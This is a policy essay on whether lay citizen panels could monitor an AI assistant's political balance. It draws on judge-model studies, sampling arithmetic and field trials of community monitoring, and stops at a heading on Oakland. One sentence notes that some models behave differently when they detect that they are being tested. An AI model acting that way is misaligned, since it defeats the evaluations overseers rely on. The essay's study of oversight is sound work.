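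OpenAI's Model Spec leaves similar room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements arose from different readings of the principles, not from carelessness. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) observes that the Model Spec has no "ground truth" for grading such judges. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a panel of five judge models became more consistent when given guidance on how to interpret a rule. But whoever writes that guidance is choosing one reading over the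 others.

**Training the model.** Once everyone agrees on a reading, whether training worked is a factual question that experts are the right people to answer. They should use several automated judges, because *SpecEval* (2025) found that two models gave slightly higher marks to their own answers when applying their own company's specification. Assessing the training requires judgement again if a model learns to satisfy the grader with little effort, for example by adding one weak sentence for the other side. A grader that checks for an opposing argument would pass that answer, but the panel might call it a token gesture.

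**Applying the rule to unforeseen cases.** The panel met in English and probably never asked how the rule should apply in Spanish. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two arguments. Setting aside differences caused by the wording of individual prompts, language and its interaction with topic explained about five times as much of the variation as the choice of model did. The researchers used one set of translations, so some of the effect may come from those particular phrases. Experts can measure such shifts, but they can't tell from the rule whether an answer in Spanish about immigration should present the sides of the American debate or those of the debate in the user's own country.

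When a model is updated, experts can give the old and new versions the same prompts and count the differences. Updates may well help. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. But behaviour can also change between releases. Anthropic regularly revises both Claude's system prompt and the character traits it uses in training, so checking only when a new model comes out could miss a change. Someone also has to judge whether a difference matters, for example when an answer gives one side of a debate a sentence instead of the paragraph it used to get.

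When a rule is revised, anyone can compare the published versions. Suppose the new version replaces "present both sides" with "present the main perspectives on which reasonable people disagree". This may be an improvement, since many questions have more than two sides, but it also lets someone decide who counts as reasonable. The original panellists are the best people to ask whether this is what they meant, though they may have forgotten, or may have voted for the same words with different things in mind. If they meant different things, there is no shared meaning to recover, and the reviewers are making a new decision. With a written record of the panel's reasons, the reviewers could at least tell when they were doing this.

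Specialists already make many decisions of this kind. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, borrows the term "subpolitics" for political choices that professional groups make using their own methods. In the political-questions example, questions about values come up again at each of these points, although the division of labour is based on the assumption that they are settled before checking begins.

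### What a lay panel could detect

Even a panel with good judgement can't recognise a failure it never sees. Suppose a fraction p of the assistant's political conversations break the rule, and the panel reads n of them at random. Each conversation has a 1 - p chance of following the rule, so the chance that all n follow it is (1 - p)^n, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 - (1 - p)^n.

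For that chance to reach 95%, (1 - p)^n must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p). If 3% of conversations fail, this comes to 98.35, so the panel needs 99 conversations. If 0.1% fail, it needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives roughly the same answers.

The table shows how much work a panel of 100 people would have if three of them read each conversation and each reading took three minutes.

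| Conversations that fail | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Readings per member | Time per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 3 | 9 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 9 | 27 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 90 | 4.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 899 | 45 hours |

The panel could find a 3% problem in minutes and a 0.1% problem in a long day. A 0.01% problem would take each member more than a working week, and the panel would have to start again after the next update.

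These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if readers recognise every failure and someone has already picked out the political conversations. If readers notice only 80% of failures, a failure rate of 3% is effectively 2.4%, and the panel needs 124 conversations. If only 1% of all conversations are political, a panel sampling from all of them would need 9,985 to have the same chance of seeing a 3% problem. To avoid reading that many, it would need a technical team to filter the conversations and some way of checking that the filter had not removed the awkward ones.

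If the panel finds no failures in 99 conversations, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. A sample of this size is also too small to show unequal treatment like that in the earlier example, where the assistant left out the opposing view in 4% of answers for one side and 8% for the other. With 99 conversations from each side, the panel would expect about four failures for one side and eight for the other, a gap that chance could easily produce.

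Lay review therefore suits failures that are fairly common and need judgement to recognise, such as a token account of the second side, loaded wording or a badly chosen pair of "sides". Rare failures, and those that show only in large comparisons, need automated search. At a million political conversations a day, even a 0.1% failure rate means 1,000 failures daily.

Automated search can look for rare failures directly by trying thousands of prompts of the kind most likely to cause them. OpenAI found that models did worse with emotionally charged questions, as did Stray and colleagues. Amayuelas and colleagues found that 88% of the total variation in their neutral passages came from differences between prompts with the same topic, language and model. A search should therefore try many wordings of each question, and the panel can judge the doubtful answers it finds.

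Searching for problems can't show how often they occur in ordinary use, so random samples of real conversations are still necessary. Researchers have also found that some models behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested, which is another reason to examine real use. Users could volunteer their conversations, with names removed, though volunteers may not be typical users.

### Whether consent covers later versions

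The panel approved its rule with one model in view. Whether the approval still holds after a year of updates depends on what the panel approved. If it approved an exact text, every revision needs a new vote, which is hardly practical. If it approved an aim, the company may change the wording and the model freely as long as the assistant still serves that aim. The second reading is more sensible, but it makes the company's authority conditional on a fact that someone has to keep checking. (Strictly, a hundred people can't consent for everyone else. They can only make a recommendation that others have reason to respect.)

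Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that the "public" of a general-purpose model also changes, because new uses bring in new people. If schools adopt the assistant in its second year, the rule starts to affect pupils and teachers, whose interests the first panel may never have considered. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that even broad agreement today would not last, because models' capabilities and social norms change, and that developers may need to ask affected people for their preferences periodically. Repeating the vote on values would update the rule, but it would not show whether the assistant had followed the old one.

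### Consultation as a shield, and the value of being able to object

Early consultation can also protect a company from deserved criticism. When a user complains of one-sided answers, the company can reply that a representative panel chose its rule. The reply is true but doesn't address the complaint, which is about the assistant's behaviour rather than the origin of the rule. Cohen and Suzor apply Arnstein's warning about empty participation to AI companies. *Beyond the Façade* (van Geuns, 2025) describes participatory bodies as a "buffer against accountability" and calls a single consultation before deployment "a grotesque absurdity".

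These are arguments about what could happen, and neither article documents an AI company using a public vote on values to deflect a complaint about a released model. Consultation can also make a company easier to criticise, because a published rule with public backing gives critics a standard to quote. How well consultation protects a company from criticism probably depends on whether anyone outside the company can show that the model breaks the rule.

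Some consultation concerns released models. OpenAI says it has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum about how ChatGPT performs in real conversations. These sessions are closer to monitoring than a vote on principles is, but giving feedback doesn't entitle people to choose which conversations are sampled or to demand an answer.

Cohen and Suzor propose contestability, meaning that the public can challenge decisions and those in charge have to respond. They think deliberation alone is not enough because a consensus may hide the people the organisers left out or the topics they kept off the agenda. Contestability requires that people can organise, that power is divided between bodies that check one another, and that people can get information from independent sources. The hypothetical panel meets none of these conditions because its members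 have dispersed, one company both writes the rule and grades the answers, and most evidence about real conversations comes from that company.

A standing lay panel would help, but it is not the only way to meet these conditions. Cohen and Suzor cite Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments. Its faults came to light through complaints, a whistle-blower, press coverage, a class action, an ombudsman, Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission, without any panel chosen by lottery. The argument for contestability therefore supports several independent ways to check a system, including lay review, and does not favour lay people over experts at every task.

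### Changing views, skewed panels and users who leave

Defenders of the division of labour can reply that public opinion changes, which makes a lay panel an unreliable monitor. If panellists have come to dislike presenting both sides, they may mark down an assistant that does exactly what the first panel asked. Organisers can reduce this risk by asking panellists separately whether the answer follows the rule and whether the rule is still a good one. A low score on the first question is a reason to correct the model, and a low score on the second is a reason to consult the public again.

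A panel may also be unrepresentative, which could change its verdict. Based on figures from Stray and colleagues, an evenly split panel would give GPT-5.4's ordinary answers an average of 0.66 and the balanced ones 0.685, so it would correctly prefer the balanced answers. If 80 of the 100 members were on the more liberal side, the averages would be 0.696 and 0.688, and the panel would slightly prefer the ordinary, slanted answers. Reporting each side's score separately, as Stray and colleagues do, removes most of this problem if each side has enough members to give a reliable average.

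Capture is harder to prevent. Bogiatzis-Gibbons supports citizens' assemblies but warns that experts can capture them if members hear no competing experts. Cohen and Suzor cite research on two digital participation schemes, Decide Madrid and vTaiwan, in which well-connected groups learned to exploit the rules. A monitoring panel would be an attractive target because it could embarrass a company or a political opponent. Selecting members by lottery makes a panel harder to pack, and hearing from rival experts makes its members harder to mislead. Professional auditors may also be captured, especially if the company they audit pays them.

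The last reply is that dissatisfied users can switch to another product, which does put some pressure on companies. Balance need not drive away many customers either, since Stray and colleagues found that balanced answers lost less than 10% of approval on average compared with answers that took the participant's own side. But switching may also reward a company for breaking the rule. On abortion, the loss was 26% among people on the conservative side, and some of them might prefer an assistant that agreed with them.

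Switching to another product may also change less than a user expects. Amayuelas and colleagues found that all 11 models they tested, from nine developers, were least even-handed on the same topics, including immigration, and leaned in the same direction. Users also can't switch to a more balanced assistant until someone finds out which one it is, and Christiano observes that consumers have the same trouble getting good information as voters do.

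## What field experiments say about lay monitoring

Economists and political scientists have tested lay monitoring in randomised trials, mostly in villages in low- and middle-income countries. They decide by lottery which villages or clinics get a monitoring scheme, then compare them with those that don't. The monitors checked roads, clinics, schools and natural resources, all of which are easier to inspect than a language model. But their task was much like the hypothetical panel's, because they had to find out whether someone had kept a promise and, if not, get the fault corrected. In several trials, monitoring had little effect.

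### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with a government grant of roughly $8,800. A team elected by the village bought the materials, hired the workers and had to account for the money at three open meetings. To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while surveyors checked local prices and asked workers what they had earned. On average, about 24% of the spending in the villages' accounts was missing from the roads.

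Before construction began, Olken told a random group of villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project. Elsewhere the chance of an audit was about 4%. Missing spending averaged 19.2% in the villages expecting an audit and 27.7% in the others. The reduction was similar in villages where auditors came only after the engineers had taken their measurements, so the threat of an audit seems to have been enough. Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

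Olken also tested two ways of involving more villagers. Some villages received 300 or 500 written invitations to the accountability meetings, because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without one. Others received the same invitations with an anonymous comment form attached, and a member of the research team read out a summary of the replies at each meeting. Invitations alone raised attendance by about 40%, and nearly all the newcomers held no official position. Villagers discussed corruption more often but seldom took serious action, such as demanding that money be returned. The two schemes reduced missing spending by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

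The invitations did reduce missing spending on labour, by 14 to 22 percentage points. A common fraud was to ask villagers to work for free and then bill the project for their wages. A labourer who discovered this could hope to be paid, whereas villagers had little to gain personally from counting loads of gravel. But the invitations did not reduce theft of materials, and unskilled labour made up only about a fifth of the cost of a road, so even a 19-point cut in missing wages would reduce total missing spending by less than 4 points.

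Olken found little sign that wage fraud was easier for villagers to detect. Their suspicions of corruption rose with overpriced materials but had almost no relation to missing wages. The effect on wages was also weaker where more workers came from other villages and so could not attend the meetings. That comparison is tentative because Olken did not randomize where the workers came from.

Villagers' suspicions were also unrelated to how much material was missing. Yet the missing money came from overstated quantities of materials and labour, not from inflated prices. The prices in the accounts closely matched those Olken's surveyors found. Officials may have overstated materials because their neighbours were unlikely to notice, though the experiment can't show their motives.

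Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 points in villages where organisers distributed the comment forms through schools, although some of the estimates were not statistically significant. It did not fall in villages where neighbourhood heads handed out the forms. The forms returned from those villages were more favourable to the project, even though more money was missing. The heads had probably given them to people who were likely to approve.

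The audits are strong evidence for professional monitoring, but the public also played a part. Auditors found a fault in 90% of villages, mostly poor paperwork that could not support a prosecution, and they read their findings aloud at a village meeting. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Villagers could vote the head out, a penalty the auditors could not impose. The audits also missed some abuses. Auditors did not check who got paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get it.

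In *Monitoring Corruption* (2020), a working paper that builds on Olken's experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista found that participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but not in those with one. Nearly half the villages were due an audit, so the overall average could have hidden a benefit in the rest. A result for part of a sample is less reliable than one for the whole, but this one suggests that lay monitoring may help most where no credible expert is checking.

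### Clinics in Uganda

The best-known success is a trial by Björkman and Svensson (2009) at 50 rural clinics in Uganda, where about half the staff were absent on a typical day. In 25 randomly chosen communities, local organisations gave residents and health workers a report card comparing their clinic with other clinics and the national standard on matters such as staff absence, how many people used the clinic and how staff treated patients. Residents and staff discussed the results, first separately and then together, and agreed on a plan. The residents then monitored whether the staff kept to it.

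A year later, deaths among children under five were lower in these communities than in the others, by 33% according to *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2019) and by 26% according to *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017). Either figure is remarkable for a programme that supplied no drugs, equipment or extra staff.

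The 2017 paper also reports that under-five mortality between 2006 and 2009 was 23% lower than in the comparison group, although the organisers had spent a total of only ten days in each community by 2009. Residents can evidently keep such a scheme going for at least four years without constant outside help.

Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues tested whether the report cards mattered by running a second trial at 25 other clinics, with the same kinds of meetings but no data on performance. These meetings had little effect on care or health. The plans from the meetings help explain why. Communities without data mostly asked for help that only outsiders could provide, such as more money from the government or charities. Those with report cards focused on problems that the staff or patients could fix themselves, including absence, opening hours and waiting times.

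The second trial had an 80% chance of detecting a 40% fall in child deaths, but it was small enough that it could easily have missed a fall of the size seen in the first. A direct comparison of the two trials found different effects on several outcomes, including infant deaths. But the trials took place at different clinics and in different years, and the researchers had not designed them to be compared. Information probably made a difference, but how much is uncertain.

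### The larger trial that found much less

In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) tested a programme closely modelled on the 2009 one. Their main comparison covered 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households. Residents again received report cards, agreed plans with staff and met them every six months to review progress.

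After 20 months, the researchers found no effect on child deaths, other health outcomes or the number of people using the centres. Care improved slightly. Patients were 2.3 percentage points more likely to say that staff had clearly explained their diagnosis, and health centres were 5.9 points less likely to have run out of important drugs. Patients were also somewhat more satisfied. But residents did no more monitoring than those in the comparison group, and staff did not feel under more pressure from them. The improvements seem to have come from health workers responding directly to the figures and meetings. Because lay monitoring hardly increased, the trial is better evidence of how hard it is to get people to monitor than of what happens when they do.

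The researchers think the results differed mainly because Uganda had become healthier. Under-five mortality was 117 per 1,000 live births at the time of the first trial and 59 at the time of theirs. When many children are dying of treatable illnesses, persuading more families to visit a clinic can save lives even if nobody pressures the staff. The table shows their comparison of six similar trials, ordered by child mortality at the start. A dash means the study did not report the result.

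| Country and starting year | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births | More citizen pressure | More use of clinics | Better care | Fewer child deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | – |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | – |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| India (Uttar Pradesh), 2016 | 78 | – | Yes | – | No |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
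| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

(The paper is inconsistent about the Indian trial. Its introduction says that the trial did affect child deaths.)

The pattern fits the explanation, though six trials in five countries can't prove it. Results within the later Ugandan trial also support it, since the programme did reduce mortality in the roughly two-fifths of areas that had recorded any child deaths at the start. The follow-up to the first trial is harder to reconcile with it. Child deaths in the comparison communities fell from 34.1 per 1,000 child-years in 2005 to 18.7 over the following years, but mortality in the communities with monitoring remained well below that. However, the communities with monitoring had a head start, and the two figures come from different surveys.

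Chance may also have played a part. The first trial had only 25 communities in its monitoring group, too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect. A statistically significant estimate from a study that small is probably too high. A true reduction of perhaps 10 or 15% would be more consistent with the later result.

The report cards may also have differed in an important way. The original ones showed staff absence, which residents could reasonably blame on the staff. Raffler and colleagues describe cards that covered patients' rights, use of services, perceived quality and satisfaction. They point out that residents can't tell from figures on outcomes whether staff are lazy or the government has failed to send supplies. In a country where both are common, health workers can plausibly blame the government.

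Bailey and Mujune, who ran the later programme, also object in *Bottom-up Accountability in Uganda* (2021) that the trial covered only the programme's first, local phase and left out later campaigns aimed at higher levels of government. Bailey and Mujune (2024) add that front-line health workers are often the least powerful people in the system. Their criticism is fair if the claim is that the whole programme failed. But because the randomised trial did not include the later campaigns, there is no equally good evidence that they succeeded.

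### Whether the conditions for success apply to AI

Lay monitoring seems to work best when monitors can see the problem, can learn something new, have a personal reason to care and can get someone to act. No trial described here varied all four conditions, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. None of the trials involved AI.

A patient can easily see that a clinic is closed. A user of the hypothetical assistant can see that an answer is one-sided but, as explained earlier, can't see whether people with the opposite view get better ones. Detecting that difference is more like detecting the missing gravel, which required engineers to dig up the road. A panel would need specialists to do the equivalent for the assistant. The Indonesian villagers didn't receive the engineers' measurements before their meetings, so the experiment doesn't show what they could have achieved with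 better evidence.

Results are more encouraging for natural resources. Slough and colleagues (2021) coordinated trials in six countries in which communities monitored shared forests or water supplies. Overall, monitoring modestly reduced resource use and increased users' knowledge and satisfaction. These communities have two advantages that AI users lack: people can see felled trees for themselves, and the neighbours who cut them down can decide to stop.

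A panel would probably learn too little from an overall compliance score, just as Ugandans couldn't tell from poor health figures whom to blame. The company could blame instructions from users or business customers, so a useful report card would separate answers given under such instructions from those given under the company's default settings. It would also compare the current version with the previous one to show whether an update had made things worse. The company controls both the defaults and the updates, so the panel could reasonably expect it to fix problems with either.

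Political balance in a chatbot is a public good, like a well-built road. Each user loses little from a slanted answer, and some will enjoy it, so an open invitation to monitor the assistant would probably attract few people beyond the already committed. Someone whose benefits an algorithm has wrongly stopped has more reason to care, like the unpaid labourer. Lay monitoring may therefore suit systems that make decisions about individuals better than general-purpose assistants, provided those individuals find out that a system was involved. Paying panellists would give them a reason to attend, but these trials don't show whether it would make them monitor carefully.

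**Getting someone to act.** Raffler and colleagues found that care improved nearly twice as much where local government officials, who unlike residents can discipline health workers, had attended the meetings. But the officials chose whether to attend, so they may have picked places that were already more likely to improve. In a Kenyan trial by Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2015), which Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues discuss, parents on school committees learned to assess teachers and had a say in whether to renew their contracts. Pupils learned significantly more.

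A legal duty isn't enough by itself. J-PAL, a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, observes that Ugandan law requires elected local leaders to oversee public services, but few monitor them regularly. Grossman and Michelitch (2018) found that publishing information about how Ugandan politicians performed improved their performance only in competitive constituencies, where voters could credibly threaten to replace them. A company with a duty to respond to an AI panel would have to answer it, but could still decline to change the model. The panel would come closer to the power the Kenyan parents had if a regulator received its findings and could order a correction.

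The comment forms also suggest that the people being monitored shouldn't control what the monitors receive. If a company chose which conversations the panel read, it would be in the same position as the neighbourhood heads who handed out forms to likely supporters. An outside body could draw the sample instead. The rise in jobs for relatives suggests a related risk. A company that knew exactly which topics the panel would test could improve those answers and neglect the rest. Changing the topics without notice would make this harder.

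Lay monitoring of AI has one large advantage over monitoring of clinics and roads, because a single panel could check an assistant on behalf of everyone who uses it. If the company then corrected the model, every user would benefit. In Uganda, residents had to monitor each health centre separately, and improving one did not help patients at the others. Fewer than 20% of households in the later trial's villages had heard of the meetings. Organisers of an AI panel would need to keep only a hundred or so people involved, and could give them far better evidence than any village received.

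## Lay bodies that kept monitoring for years

The field trials followed villages for a few years at most, and outside organisations had to set up most of the schemes. Some lay bodies have kept monitoring for much longer, usually because a law gives them the job. Five examples are the bodies that monitor prisons in England and Wales, an oil terminal in Alaska, a regional parliament in Belgium, a public works scheme in India and surveillance technology in Oakland, California. The oldest dates from 1898 and the newest from 2019. All five have lasted longer than assemblies whose role ends with their report, but they differ a good deal in how often anyone acts on their findings.

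### Prisons in England and Wales

Every prison in England and Wales has an Independent Monitoring Board (IMB), a group of unpaid members of the public who check how the prison treats its inmates. *Prison watchdog merger spells the end for Independent Monitoring Boards* (2026), an article in the prisoners' newspaper Inside Time, traces the boards to the Prison Act of 1898. They took their present name in 2003. Similar boards cover young offender institutions and immigration detention.

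The justice secretary appoints the members. Under *The Prison Rules 1999*, a term lasts up to three years, and nobody with an interest in a contract to supply the prison may serve. Members may enter any part of the prison at any time, interview any prisoner where officers can't see or hear them, and read the prison's records, apart from those on covert surveillance and informants. They must hear any complaint a prisoner brings them, tell the justice secretary at once about any abuse they discover, and report on the prison at least once a year.

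The boards use these powers often. Independent Monitoring Boards' *National Annual Report 2025* (2026) estimates that 1,030 members of 133 boards made 37,870 visits in 2025, or more than five a week per board. The average member visited about once every ten days. Some members stay for many years. Jane Leech, for example, joined in 2006 and became interim national chair in 2026. IMB members have a defined job and prisons must let them in, whereas most members of Scotland's climate assembly gradually stopped taking part after their mandate ended.

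Frequent visits reveal what an institution is normally like, which an occasional inspection can miss. In 2025, boards saw great efforts to repair prison buildings before inspectors arrived. In young offender institutions, they saw staff temporarily open disused areas while senior leaders were visiting.

The best-documented recent result concerns PAVA, an irritant similar to pepper spray that prison officers carry. In October 2025 the boards' national chair was about to publish an open letter on the use of force. While the prison service was checking the letter's facts, it came out that officers at one prison had recorded about 40% of their PAVA use in May 2025 incorrectly. The prison's leaders already knew, but the national team responsible for use of force did not find out until the boards made contact. The prison then agreed to take extra steps to make its records accurate.

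Volunteers who monitor flights that remove people from the UK found that hospital staff in secure mental health units were serving removal papers on patients. After the national chair complained, the Home Office said this would stop.

Officials could fix both of these faults cheaply. Boards have much less success when the remedy needs a lot of money or a change of policy. At Long Lartin, a high-security prison, the main kitchen went out of use in mid-2024. The board raised the problem in its annual report and wrote to the minister in October 2025, but by early 2026 the prison still had no reopening date, despite spending more than £1 million on repairs and temporary arrangements. Independent Monitoring Boards' *A system stuck in decline* (2026) acknowledges that boards have repeatedly raised many of the most serious concerns over the past decade. The Prison Reform Trust, a charity, complains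 in *PRT comment* (2026) that ministers and the prison service have too often "noted and ignored" the boards' warnings.

The rules on the boards' work don't require the minister to reply to the boards. Ministers often reply anyway, and in 2026 they replied on the day the national report came out. Timpson and Richards (2026), in *Publication of the IMB National Annual Report 2025*, responded theme by theme and credited an earlier IMB report with contributing to clearer rules on prisoners' property. But their section on the use of force doesn't mention PAVA or tasers, the two weapons that had most worried the boards.

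A duty to respond also achieves little if officials can choose which question to answer. The board at Low Newton, a women's prison, reported that women were arriving after many hours in vans with men who had verbally abused them, sometimes without access to a proper toilet. The response dealt mainly with whether the transport companies had met the performance targets in their contracts.

### When a board sees too little

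The best-known failure was at Brook House, an immigration removal centre near Gatwick Airport. In 2017 a detention officer, Callum Tulley, secretly filmed colleagues abusing detained people there. The centre's monitoring board had wide rights of access, but its members saw no sign of the abuse. The public inquiry into Brook House found, in *Over-reliance on external organisations*, that the board had not done enough to monitor how staff treated people and had grown too close to the Home Office and to G4S, the company that ran the centre. Tulley told the inquiry that he was never aware of staff abusing anyone in front of the board.

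Staff can behave well while a visitor is in the room, so monitors depend on detained people to tell them what happens at other times. According to the Brook House Inquiry's *Inspection and monitoring*, many people held at the centre had never heard of the board, and some did not believe it was independent. Professional inspectors also missed the abuse. They did not inspect the centre during the months the inquiry examined, and the inquiry judged their previous report too positive in places.

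A legal right to information doesn't guarantee that a board will get it. In 2025 boards in immigration detention reported that officials had delayed, questioned or refused requests for information that members were entitled to. Boards in young offender institutions often struggled to get figures on how long boys spent out of their rooms.

Recruitment is an equally serious problem. Inside Time's *IMBs told* (2025) put the number of vacancies at 700. If 1,030 members were in post, about two places in five were empty. Manchester prison's board had so few members that it published no annual report for three years, though the rules require one every year. The board still did some work, since the national report for 2025 includes its account of collapsed drains and a week in which half the prison had no water.

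The volunteers are also unrepresentative of the public. Among the three-quarters of board members who have stated their ethnicity, 91% are white. A board that recruits whoever applies will probably attract people with free time and an interest in prisons. That helps explain their commitment, but it may make it harder for some prisoners to trust them.

The shortage led to a dispute about how members should spend their time. Prisoners can ask the board for help when the prison's own complaints system has failed them. In 2025 the civil servants who support the boards told members to spend less time on these requests, arguing that solving one prisoner's problem hides the fault in the system that caused it. Some members were furious. One told Inside Time that prisoners would lose confidence in boards that sent them a standard letter, and would stop supplying the information that monitoring depends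 on. The civil servants were right that a board with little more than half its members can't chase every lost parcel, but Brook House shows what members can miss when the people inside don't talk to them.

The ministry responsible for prisons also sponsors the boards' staff. Responding to a government consultation, Independent Monitoring Boards (2020) argued that their national organisation needed its own legal basis to be properly independent of the departments it monitors. Local boards have had one for more than a century, but they can't easily run their own training, recruitment and legal advice.

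### The oil terminal in Prince William Sound

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress concluded that complacency in industry and government had contributed to the disaster. In the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, it provided for local citizens to monitor the oil terminals and tankers in the Sound and in Cook Inlet, further west. Since then, the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council has monitored the terminal at Valdez, which the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company operates, and the tankers that load there.

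Local organisations choose the council's directors. Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council's *Minutes Annual Board Meeting* (2026) list representatives of towns such as Cordova and Valdez, a fishing association, an Alaska Native corporation, village mayors, environmental and recreation groups, and the state chamber of commerce. Directors don't need to be engineers, and the council hires staff and consultants for the technical work. Most directors represent people who would lose money, food or a way of life in another spill, so they have the personal stake that many villagers in the Indonesian road trial lacked.

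Alyeska funds the council under a contract that also gives the council access to the terminal. The payments began at about $2 million a year and are due for as long as oil flows through the pipeline. This is unusually secure funding for a lay body, though it comes from the company the council monitors. Alyeska can't stop paying because it dislikes a report, but the two sides periodically renegotiate the amount, and a council that expects to ask for more may have a reason to be tactful.

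Much of the work of the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council is routine. It reviews the plans for preventing and cleaning up spills from the terminal and the tankers, with a budget of $80,000 for the 2027 financial year. A council planning paper proposes making this review a "protected project", exempt from the scoring that decides which other projects get money. This is sensible, because checking the same plans again will rarely look as attractive as a new study.

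The council must also renew its official status every year. The Coast Guard's *Application for Recertification of Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council* (2026) invited public comment on whether the council should continue from March 2026 to February 2027, and 70 comments came in. Each renewal lets local people object if the council stops representing them and lets the federal government withdraw its recognition.

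In 2023 the council published a report on safety at the terminal by Billie Garde, a lawyer who specialises in whistle-blowing. Current and former workers had brought their concerns to the council, and the report concluded that the terminal's safety systems had serious weaknesses. Company employees evidently saw the council as independent enough to confide in, whereas many people at Brook House did not see their board that way. One weakness was that the council had relied on insiders to come forward. It could also only recommend changes, because neither Alyeska nor the regulators have to take its advice.

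### The citizens' council in East Belgium

The German-speaking Community of Belgium has about 80,000 people and its own parliament. In February 2019 the parliament voted unanimously to create the permanent citizens' dialogue described in *Oversight of deliberative democracy initiatives* (2019). Each year, a standing Citizens' Council of 24 people chooses topics for one to three citizens' assemblies of 25 to 50 members each. The council then checks what the parliament has done about the assemblies' recommendations.

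When a recommendation wins enough support in an assembly's final vote, parliament has to discuss it and justify its response, particularly if it decides to do nothing. Recommendations with less support are for information only. The council, which outlives each assembly, can later ask about progress. Scotland's climate assembly lacked this follow-up.

The council's members are former assembly members, drawn by lot to serve for 18 months. They already know how an assembly works, and their terms are staggered, so new members always join experienced ones. Without such an arrangement, a body can lose its experience quickly. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, for example, used a single group of 99 people for several topics from 2016, but only about a third of those who discussed climate change had also taken part in its earlier work on abortion.

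The parliament pays for the dialogue, and its permanent secretariat was designed to have one full-time employee, who has to help organise the assemblies, support the council and track old recommendations. In a busy year, tracking recommendations is the easiest of these tasks to postpone.

The main documented result is that the process has continued. The first assembly, on nursing care, began in 2020, and later ones dealt with inclusive education and housing. Politicians have had to publicly revisit each set of recommendations. It is harder to say how many policies changed as a result, for the same reasons as in Scotland.

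The council's weakness is that it monitors promises more than results. It may ask parliament whether a measure to improve nursing homes has gone ahead, but it has no inspectors to send to the homes. If a minister reports that the measure is in place, the council has to rely on residents, staff or journalists to say whether anything has improved.

### Social audits in India

India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005 promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year, on projects such as roads and ponds. The Act required each *gram sabha*, the assembly of all voters in a village, to monitor these projects and hold regular social audits, in which residents compare the official records with what they know happened. Local officials must hand over attendance rolls, bills and measurements of the work.

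Andhra Pradesh, a state in the south-east, began holding these audits in 2006 and soon held them more systematically than most other states. In 2009 it set up a separate society to run them. Full-time staff train village auditors, many of them young people from families who have worked on the scheme. The auditors go from house to house and ask workers whether they worked the days recorded under their names and received the wages. They also inspect the finished projects, then read out their findings at a village meeting. Officials have to answer at a public hearing for the wider area.

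This division of labour avoids several problems the field trials revealed. Workers don't need to find the fraud themselves, because auditors bring the official record to their door. A labourer who sees six days' pay recorded for work that never took place can say so immediately. Workers also have a reason to care, since the missing wages may be their own.

The central government pays for the audits, up to 0.5% of what a state spends on the scheme. The funding therefore grows with the amount that needs checking, which makes it better than a fixed grant. But the central government has to release the money and the state has to pass it on, so late payment can still delay the audits.

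The audits have uncovered faked attendance rolls and other fraud, and officials have repaid some of the money. It is less clear whether the audits deter fraud. *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery* (2014), by Farzana Afridi and Vegard Iversen, used official audit reports from Andhra Pradesh. It found that the audits were good at detecting irregularities, but there was little sign that repeated audits reduced the total. The average loss from each labour irregularity fell modestly, while irregularities over materials increased. Officials seldom faced serious punishment.

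Olken's trial in Indonesia produced a similar split between wages and materials. In Andhra Pradesh, officials may have moved the fraud to materials, where it was harder to see, since workers know how many days they worked but probably not how many bags of cement went into a wall.

The same law has produced very different results elsewhere. Many states have held audits late or irregularly. In Rajasthan, where campaigners had pioneered public hearings on village spending in the 1990s, protests by elected village heads stalled an official round of audits in 2009 and 2010. Rajasthan's activists were more experienced, but Andhra Pradesh had senior officials who wanted the audits and an organisation to carry them out. In December 2025 India's parliament passed a law to replace the 2005 Act that governed these audits.

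### Surveillance technology in Oakland

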